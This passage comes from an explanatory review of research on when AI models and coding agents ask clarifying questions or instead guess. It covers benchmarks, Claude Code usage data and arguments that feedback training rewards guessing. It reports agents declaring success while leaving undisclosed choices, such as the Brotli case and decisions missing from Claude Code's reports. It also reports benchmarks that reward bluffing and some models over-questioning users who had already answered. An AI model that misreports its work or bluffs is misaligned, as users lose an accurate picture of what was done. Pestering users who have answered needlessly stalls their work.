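When Poelitz and colleagues instead filled the board with pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved most of their probability from the right piece to a similar one, and generally did not divide it among the similar pieces. They were therefore better at detecting a vague instruction than at detecting when the surroundings made a specific one ambiguous. The Alex request belongs to the second type, because the name is ambiguous only in light of the address book.

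None of the models asked often.

| Model | Asked when it saw pictures of the pieces | Asked when it read descriptions of the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5 asked less than half as often as GPT-5, so the increase among newer models in HumanAgencyBench does not hold for every task. About a third of GPT-5.5's placements from pictures were wrong, counting only turns where it placed a piece under both formats, so near-perfect accuracy does not explain why it asked less.

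When the models did ask, they nearly always named the piece they were unsure about. When given pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the AI in the original recordings had placed a wrong piece and on 11% of the turns where that AI had placed the right one. With written descriptions, the difference was too small to be reliable. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for a meaningful comparison.

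All three models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when they were less certain, as measured by how spread out their stated probabilities were. But this uncertainty was a poor guide to their mistakes. Hedging whenever the entropy of those probabilities was above its median would have flagged 57–68% of the wrong placements, but also 41–48% of the correct ones.

### Whether a hedge helps the user

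Poelitz and colleagues also tested what users need. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece, and asked whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of these placements were correct. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
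|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with a hedge on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with a hedge where GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were spread out | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell correct placements from wrong ones at all. GPT-4.1 often repeated the person's vague words, which gave participants nothing to check. A precise description made people less likely to accept wrong placements, and it did not require the AI to notice that it might be mistaken. This supports the advice to state an assumption even when confident in it.

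Hedges helped more when the researchers, who knew the right answers, added them only to wrong placements. A real assistant would have to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues used GPT-4.1's stated probabilities to decide which placements to hedge, people rejected more of the correct placements and still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The study concludes that badly aimed hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is thin, because the differences between these hedges and a description alone were not statistically significant. The test also made it hard for hedges to help, because GPT-4.1's stated probabilities on these turns were no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. Of the placements that received a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so the hedges were close to random. Hedges from a model with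 better estimates might do more good. Participants were also judging recordings, and people solving their own puzzle might check more carefully.

### Difficult users and longer conversations

In most of these tests, one good answer would settle the matter. Real users may reply vaguely, contradict themselves or refuse to say more. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, took 1,020 unclear requests, most of them written by language models, and continued each with six types of simulated user. One request is for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates and budget. The replies include:

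- Kyoto, with exact dates and a budget
- somewhere in Japan in early spring
- Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower
- a cheap trip, followed by a request to make it fancy
- a question about whether Japan is safe
- an instruction to just make the plan

In this benchmark, the assistant is expected to answer the precise user and the one who refuses to clarify, and to ask the other four again. Models are instructed to choose between answering and asking, so the results measure how well they judge which to do, not how often they ask by default. The table shows how often five of the ten models made the expected choice.

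| Model | Answered the precise user | Answered the user who refused to clarify | Asked the other four users again (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% |

Luo and colleagues describe a consistent bias toward answering too early. That fits Qwen2.5-7B, but several of the stronger models instead asked too many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question of 63% of the users who had just given precise details, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so with more than 85% of those who had refused to clarify. A user who has said that anything is fine is unlikely to answer the next question informatively, so under the theory the assistant should act.

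The models' reported scores also fall sharply as conversations continue. GPT-4.1's average fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 87.4% to 50.6% and then to 20.9%. Much of the drop between the first two turns may come from the scoring. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within a point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average across the six user types. This would be expected if a second turn counted as correct only when the first was correct too. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 53.4% on the first turn and averaged 71.2% across user types. The product is 38.0%, the same as its second-turn score. If so, most models did somewhat worse on the second turn taken alone, but the drop was much smaller than the drop in the published scores.

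The third turn includes only the four types of user whom the benchmark expects the model to question again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely stops asking, saw its score rise there from 64.4% to 79.7%. These scores don't measure whether a person would welcome a third question, because the expected choices came from how Luo and colleagues built the dialogues. Nobody checked whether asking again led to a better trip plan.

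The researchers also split the decision into steps, in which the model tracks what is missing, guesses the type of user and then decides whether to ask. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its score with users who refused to clarify from 44.4% to 81.7%. However, the model chose from the same six types of user that the researchers had used to create the test, whereas real users don't fall into six known types.

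### When people ask

People don't ask about every ambiguity either, so a model that rarely asks isn't necessarily worse than a human helper. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares models with people using 100 recorded conversations from a Minecraft building game, in which an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" assembles it from coloured blocks.

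The human participants asked at least one clarifying question in 77% of the conversations, but they almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one" referred to. Of the 40 such phrases that Madge and colleagues examined, only one was even loosely related to a later clarifying question. People asked about missing details, such as which colour to use or which way the blocks should face. They also interrupted to check whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could save the architect several instructions.

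In many cases, the ambiguity didn't matter. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes little difference what "that" refers to. Builders often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which none of the tested models did.

The models asked more than human builders did about ambiguous phrases and less about the task. For 16 phrases that referred to something in the game world, the human builders asked no relevant questions, while Llama 3.3 70B asked five and DeepSeek-R1 8B asked three. These numbers are very small, and only one person judged which questions were relevant. The comparison also favoured the models, because they were told they must include a question if anything was potentially unclear, while the human builders were just playing the game.

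Builders sometimes made extra work for themselves by guessing. In one conversation, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The builder started without asking and later had to make extensive changes. A model given the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular plane, a question that might have prevented the mistake. But in Minecraft a builder can remove a misplaced block in a moment, so placing a block and then asking "like that?" is often quicker than asking first.

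## How coding agents handle underspecified tasks

A wrong guess in a software project is usually harder to undo than a misplaced block in Minecraft, because later work builds on it. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and changes a program's files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next, often for dozens of steps before the user checks anything. If it misreads the request at step 3, everything it writes up to step 60 may rest on that misreading. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* that early errors can propagate this way and lead to incorrect code or wasted computation.

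Some gaps in a request appear only once the work is under way. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" to Requests, a Python library that programs use to fetch web pages (Brotli is a compression format). The agent made the change, updated the documentation and reported success. But the new feature needed version 1.25 of another library, and Requests still accepted versions as old as 1.21.1. A programmer with version 1.24 would read in the documentation that Requests supports Brotli, but the feature wouldn't work. The agent could have raised the minimum version, added a warning or accepted the problem. The request didn't specify which, and few users would have thought to address this in advance.

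An agent can also fill many gaps itself by reading the code or running a test, and a question is worth less if the agent can easily find the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes gaps that an agent can research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit but can look it up in the expense policy, so it only asks whether to fetch that document from the shared drive.

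Most of what agents do can be reversed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking the user first is most useful before these actions, as with the salary review that nobody could take back.

### Approving actions, plans and finished work

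Users can make a coding agent ask before it acts, even when it doesn't notice that it should. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs permission to edit a file, run a command or read a file outside the folder it started in, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. In other Anthropic products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they might let Claude read their calendar without asking but require approval for each invitation it sends.

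Approving actions one at a time helps users stop harmful commands but is a poor way to catch misunderstandings. If a user asks an agent to "normalize" some data, a prompt for permission to edit the file looks the same whether the agent is about to use z-scores or min–max scaling. Anthropic also says that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. In the off-switch game, an agent that waits for approval from someone who approves everything does no better than one that acts at once.

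In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent asks for approval once, at the start. It shows the user a plan, which the user can edit before the agent acts on it. If the plan mentions z-scores, for example, the user can object then. But the plan can't include a choice that nobody has noticed yet, such as which library versions to support.

An agent can report such choices when it finishes. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that does this. A second model reviews the request and the changed code, without seeing the agent's report, and lists decisions that the request left open. They tested it on 40 small changes to real Python projects. Only 4% of the decisions in Claude Code's reports came with an explanation of what the request had left open, compared with 60% when the add-on was used. The second model also found 116 decisions that were missing from the agent's reports.

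The add-on listed 262 decisions, or between six and seven for each change to a single function, which is a lot to read. No developers took part, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone would have caught a mistake by reading them. In the Brotli demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds to write the code, and the add-on took another 90 seconds to prepare its report.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This may be a sensible way to supervise edits that can be undone, but it is riskier for emails, which may be sent before the user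 reacts.

A coding agent can be sure what the user wants and still lack permission to do it. For example, it may know that the user wants a failing test to pass, but the change it is considering would alter a customer database it isn't authorized to touch. Asking what the user meant wouldn't help. The agent needs authorization to make the change, or access controls that block it regardless of the agent's judgment.

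### Software issues with the details removed

The most detailed study of how coding agents handle missing information is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and other issues from 12 real Python projects. Human reviewers had judged each issue complete enough to solve, and each comes with tests that check the solution. *Ambig-SWE* used GPT-4o to shorten each issue, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail, and then compared three settings.

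| Setting | What the agent receives | Whether it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue | No |
| Hidden | The shortened issue | No |
| Interaction | The shortened issue | Yes, and its instructions require it to |

In the Interaction setting, GPT-4o played the user. It had the original issue and the locations of the files that needed changing. If the agent asked about anything else, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have that information.

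All six models solved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, by up to 74%. This is a relative increase, so going from 20% of issues solved to 35% would be a gain of about 74%. All six still did significantly worse than in Full. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These percentages include issues that the agent would have solved without asking. Suppose a model solves 50 issues in Full, 25 in Hidden and 40 in Interaction. It reaches 80% of its Full performance, but asking questions recovers only 15 of the 25 issues it lost, or 60%. Some models did fairly well in Hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions, which was so expensive that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on only 100 issues in that setting. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied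 the missing details from its own knowledge, perhaps because its training data had included the projects.

The stronger models also asked better questions. The Claude Sonnet models typically read the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, sometimes about things they could have looked up, and DeepSeek-v2 often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but both obtained about the same amount of information, as measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trains a model to ask questions that users can answer.

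In this setting, the user sometimes told the model which files to change, which is unrealistically helpful because people who report bugs often don't know. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13% of the issues where it got this information and 5% of the others. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, so knowing the files might not explain the whole difference.

### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

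The models almost never asked questions when they weren't instructed to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the agent randomly received either the complete or the shortened issue and could choose whether to ask. A neutral instruction told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. A moderate one told it to make sure it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and a strong one said asking was critical to success. Each cell in the table gives the share of shortened issues the model asked about, followed by the share of complete ones.

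| Model | Neutral instruction | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to asking only when something was missing, making the right choice 89% of the time with the strong instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate instruction, at 84%. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every issue, complete or not, once it received any encouragement, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the instructions to ask became stronger, and nobody has explained why.

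The experiment counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, on the grounds that models rarely recover if they start without asking. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would be recorded as not asking. This could disadvantage the Claude Sonnet models, which tended to explore before asking.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that the vague issues people write contain more error messages, code snippets and links than the shortened ones. Gaps in the real issues are probably harder to notice but easier to fill by investigating. The simulated user was more patient than many real users, and the newest of the six models dates from 2025. The results are convincing evidence that a cooperative user's answers help an agent, but much weaker evidence about how often a current agent asks.

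### Giving the decision to a separate component

A coding agent may not check whether it has understood the request while it is fixing a bug. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave that job to a second agent, which reviews what the coding agent is about to do and asks for clarification when information is missing. On an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and its success rate came close to that of agents given complete instructions.

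*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to get a similar effect with one agent and a more elaborate prompt. At every step, the agent rates its doubt about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action, and it must ask if the doubt reaches a set threshold. The prompt instructs it to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. This separates doubt about what the user wants from technical doubt, such as whether a fix will work, which the agent can settle with a test.

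The agent in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps a written list of the details it needs and updates it as it talks to the user, explores the code and checks its solution. The list lets the agent record gaps that turn up halfway through a task. Across the models tested, this agent had the highest average success rate and the lowest average cost.

### Short programming problems

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested question-asking on its own, using 750 small problems with no project to explore. Each problem had three versions: one without its goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. The eleven coding models and agents tested generally asked good questions. In a scripted conversation, GPT-5-Coder got the user to supply 95% of the missing conditions and needed an average of 1.5 turns to settle each one, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

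These scores are high partly because Li and colleagues scored only the questions. In their single-turn test, the expected reply was a set of clarifying questions, and all 2,250 versions had something missing. ClarEval is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would ask if it could write code straight away.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models incomplete programming problems and had them either ask one question or hand in finished code. They could ask again after each answer. Two PhD students had removed one to three details from each of 419 competition problems and written down the question that would recover each detail. Recovering every detail took an average of 1.65 questions per problem. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and GPT-4o asked 1.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions weren't about the missing details.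 When a problem was missing two details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions (0.24) and solved 34% of the incomplete problems, compared with 38% without it. It solved slightly more of the complete problems.

But at least one of the details that the students removed could be inferred from the rest of the problem. The problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. That sentence follows from the numbers, since the stack can't be empty before the 100th operation. Fang and colleagues attribute the model's failure to an unasked question, but its program failed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the first line of the problem. If other problems have the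 same flaw, the benchmark overstates how many questions the models should have asked.

In October 2026, the same group published *CONTRA*, which reports results for newer models on these problems and 80 complete ones and introduces a method for choosing questions. For each possible question, a model generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. The method keeps the question only if the two sets of programs give consistently different results on the same input. This is a rough version of the value-of-information test because it keeps questions whose answers would change the code, even if the change wouldn't matter to the user. The method then picks each next question based on the user's earlier answers, up to a limit of five.

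| Model | Needed questions it asked, by default | Share of its questions that were needed | Needed questions it asked, with CONTRA | Share of its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 21% | 35% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% | 37% | 50% |

By default, GPT-5.5 did not ask 85% of the questions the students had written down, but most of the questions it did ask were on target. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting.

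More questions led to only slightly better code. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked more than twice as many of the needed questions, but the share of incomplete problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. On the same problems, Edwards and Schuster's two-agent design raised GPT-5.5's share to 63.7% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1% to 55.5%. Presumably the models guessed many of the missing details correctly. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in *ClarifyCodeBench* that some models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make guessing easier than in a company's private code.

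Asking may help more when there is more to decide. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks from three benchmarks, including one for websites and one for games. Codex did better working from a written requirements document than from the user's initial request, even if a model had written the document without consulting the user. It did better still when the document came out of a conversation with the user. So the benefit came partly from spelling out the requirements and partly from what the user added.

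### What Claude Code does with real users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives a more favourable picture, based on 500,000 real interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users interrupted only slightly more often.

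This count covers much more than questions about unclear requests. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
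| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were clearly about what the user had asked for. Including every choice between approaches raises the share to 48%, though some of those choices were probably technical. Requests for access or approval may not have involved any uncertainty about what the user wanted.

The sessions also can't show how many questions the agent should have asked. Benchmark researchers know which details are missing because they removed them, but Anthropic knows only when the agent stopped. If Claude Code had asked questions in 4% of turns on simple tasks and 9% on complex ones (invented figures), those rates would fit Anthropic's description, but the agent could still have failed to ask about most of the missing details. GPT-5.5 behaved a little like this on the competition problems, where it asked few questions but most were good.

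Differences in product and instructions probably also explain some of the contrast. In the Hidden setting of *Ambig-SWE*, the prompt didn't mention questions and there was nobody to answer them. Claude Code has a user who can answer, and Anthropic cautions that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Anthropic also trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing when it might otherwise have assumed an answer.

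Claude Code alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model ask the questions it needs to. When Fang and colleagues ran it with another developer's model, Qwen3.8-27B, it asked only 6% of the needed questions on the competition problems. OpenHands, another coding agent, asked 8% with the same model, and it also asked something on a third of the complete problems, compared with 5% for Claude Code. The comparison didn't include Claude Code with one of Anthropic's own models, so it can't separate the effect of Anthropic's training from the effect of real conversations being an easier setting.

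Users' interruptions offer some evidence that Claude Code still goes ahead without information it needs. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those users were correcting ordinary mistakes, but others were giving the agent information it needed and hadn't asked for.

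## Whether training on human feedback rewards guessing

A common explanation for why assistants go ahead without asking is that feedback training rewards them for it. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters compare single next messages, without seeing how the conversation goes on.
2. They prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question.
3. The reward model, which learns to predict their choices, picks up this preference.
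4. The trained assistant then guesses in cases where asking would serve the user better.

Zhang and colleagues present this account as speculation. Su and Cardie also attribute models' failure to ask about ambiguity they can recognise to the rewards used in training, but their experiments don't test this explanation. The conclusion depends on all four premises, and some are much better supported than others.

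### From a 70% majority to a model that hardly ever asks

Suppose raters compare two replies to the request "send the report to Alex." The assistant sends the report to the first Alex in one reply and asks "Which Alex do you mean?" in the other. Each rater imagines being the user, and 70% of them have the first Alex in mind. If those raters prefer the guess and the other 30% prefer the question, the guess wins 70% of the comparisons.

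A standard reward model turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each reply gets a score r, and

P(guess preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_guess − r_question)))

To predict a 70% win rate, the reward model has to score the guess ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the question.

This modest difference can have a large effect. In the usual form of RLHF, developers maximise the score minus a penalty, scaled by a parameter β, for drifting away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.85/β). If the original model guessed and asked equally often, then at β = 1 the trained model would guess 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer a guess. At β = 0.1 it would guess about 4,800 times for every question it asked. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but the formula shows how a model could almost never ask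 even though nearly a third of raters wanted it to.

If raters saw the next turn, asking the question could satisfy every user, since each report would reach the right person, whereas guessing satisfies only 70% of users. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that raters answer the clarifying question and then judge what the assistant does next.

Raters who see further ahead may still favor guessing. Suppose that sending the report to the right Alex is worth 10 if done at once and 9 if done after a question, while sending it to the wrong Alex is worth 0. If a guess is right for 70% of users, guessing is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9. Yet 70% of raters would pick the guess, because they would rather have 10 than 9. A comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not how strongly, so the 70% who gain 1 point from the guess outweigh the 30% who lose 9. Asking comes out ahead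 only if raters overlook small delays, or if developers count how many users each reply satisfies.

The result also depends on whether raters notice that there are two Alexes. If two in seven of the raters with the first Alex in mind preferred the question anyway, perhaps because they noticed the second, the comparison would be a tie. If nobody noticed the second Alex, raters would always prefer the guess. That may well happen with questions such as when the first Harry Potter film came out, since few people know there are two answers.

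### What raters see

The claim that raters compare single messages fits the published methods. Zhang and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), the source of a widely used Anthropic dataset, as an example of standard practice. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes language models trained with RLHF as optimised for a single step of interaction.

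Unlike real users, raters usually have no intent of their own. A rater judging the Alex request has no report to send and no contacts called Alex. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to be more reliable when one reply is clearly better than another. But when the choice is between a plausible guess and a sensible question, neither is clearly better. The 70/30 example generously assumes that every rater has a definite reading in mind.

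### What raters prefer

Whether raters prefer an answer over a clarifying question depends partly on what developers tell them to look for. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters often judge broad qualities such as helpfulness, which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A question like "Which Alex do you mean?" will score poorly with raters who take helpful to mean informative or actionable, unless the instructions explain that a necessary question counts as help.

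The wording of the question put to raters can affect which behaviour they prefer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only this question, with nine people in each group. One version steered raters toward judging behaviour by the reward it had collected so far, and another toward judging how close the decisions were to the best possible ones. Their choices moved toward the standard that the wording suggested. A clarifying question does badly by the first standard, because it achieves nothing until the user replies, but it can do very well by the second. The experiment was small and wasn't about clarifying questions, so it shows only that raters' preference for answers need not be fixed.

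There is little direct evidence of what raters prefer. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference data for training language models, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. These figures imply that when only one reply in a pair contained a question, the reply without a question was preferred at least 57% of the time.

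The argument predicts this pattern, but a language model made the judgments in UltraFeedback, not people. The search also counted every kind of question, including offers such as "Would you like to know more?" The rejected replies may have been worse in other ways too. Most importantly, the figures combine clear requests with unclear ones. If somebody asks for the Greek word for city state, a rater should prefer *polis* to a question. The argument holds only if raters prefer answers even when a request is ambiguous, and a total for the whole dataset can't show whether they do.

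*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding recurring differences between the two replies in a pair without researchers deciding in advance what to look for. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a complicated numerical representation into separate features that people can often describe in words. One of the paper's examples is "answers directly without clarifying questions", so some preference data does contain the contrast a reward model would need to learn about asking. The feature's existence doesn't show whether raters prefer replies that ask, or whether their preference changes when a request is unclear.

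### What the reward model learns

A reward model scores a reply based on both the request and the reply. In principle, it can learn to score clarifying questions highly after vague requests and poorly after clear ones, if the raters' choices follow that pattern.

Common ways of cleaning the data make this harder. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice, and they remove or give less weight to comparisons that divide raters. Taking the majority's choice exaggerates the preference for guessing. In the Alex example, the guess wins the vote 78% of the time with three raters per comparison and 84% with five. The difference in score rises from 0.85 with one rater to 1.29 with three and 1.64 with five.

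Removing contested comparisons could also lead training to reward guessing, even if no rater makes a bad choice. If raters split 70/30 over Alex, the comparison may never reach the reward model. The remaining data would consist mostly of requests that everybody reads the same way, for which an answer is better than a question. A reward model trained on them could learn to prefer answers in general and apply this preference to ambiguous requests it has never seen. One way to test this hypothesis would be to give a reward model a clear and an ambiguous version of the same request and check whether a clarifying question scores better, relative to an answer, after the ambiguous one.

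### What preference training did to questions

*Grounding Gaps* is the best-known evidence that feedback training makes models ask less. Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of "grounding acts", the things people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement such as "I see" signals understanding.

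The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then identified the grounding acts in both versions. In one lesson, a student explains that she leads her class and compares the role to a president or mayor. The human teacher checks what she means by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

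On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. That figure matches the average of the drops that Shaikh and colleagues report for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%), so it mostly reflects acts other than clarifying questions. The rates they list for each set of conversations imply smaller drops for follow-ups (about half) and acknowledgements (about three-quarters). People also seldom used clarifications, which made up 3.8% of the teachers' messages, 3.1% of the supporters' and 0.3% of the persuaders'. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.6% of its messages as a teacher and never in the other two roles.

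This comparison can't explain why GPT-3.5 asked so little, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. Shaikh and colleagues therefore measured open models on the emotional support conversations before and after preference training. They trained Mistral 7B themselves, using UltraFeedback, and also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on preferences from real people. Some versions used PPO, which relies on a reward model, and others used DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the preferences. The table gives the share of messages that contained each kind of act.

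| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral after imitating sample conversations | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO as well | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama before any fine-tuning | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama after imitating sample conversations | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama after DPO as well | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
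| Llama after PPO as well | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes grounding. The table supports this for follow-up questions, whose rate fell by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons. But clarifications became more common in Mistral after DPO and in Llama after PPO, and slightly less common in Llama after DPO. These changes are all tiny. The supporters wrote roughly a thousand messages in total, so Mistral's increase from 0.5% to 0.9% amounts to about five extra clarifications. When a model asks for clarification in only one message out of 200, the rate also can't fall much further.

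The broader conclusion rests largely on another measure, how closely the models agreed with the human supporter about when to use each act. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, Llama's score for clarifications fell from 14 to 5 after DPO and to 7 after PPO. Mistral's agreement also declined for all three acts during preference training. These models may have asked for clarification about as often as before but at worse moments. However, there were so few clarifications that placing a handful differently could change the score considerably.

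Follow-up questions are relevant too, because some of them also help clarify what the user wants. In one of the emotional support conversations, a woman said her friends were upset with her for leaving for a new job. The human supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?" Her answer would help the supporter tell whether she wanted to talk about her friends or had doubts about the move. The drop in follow-ups is therefore some evidence that preference training discourages useful questions. But many follow-ups just keep a conversation going, and an assistant needs fewer of those when its task is to send a report.

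The study also can't show that more questions would have helped, because nobody continued the conversations after the models' messages. Evidence that questions help comes from other experiments, such as the one in which GPT-4 recommended more suitable films after asking simulated users a few questions.

Feedback training probably doesn't always produce an assistant that guesses. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did far better than many older models on HumanAgencyBench's incomplete requests, and Anthropic rewards Claude in training for pausing when it might otherwise have assumed an answer. Whether an assistant guesses seems to depend on what its developers reward.

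### Tests that give no credit for a question

Pressure to guess could come from tests as well as from raters' feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests developers use to compare their models reward bluffing. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification, earns 0. An answer with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than a question. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

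They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 70% sure.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Better choice |
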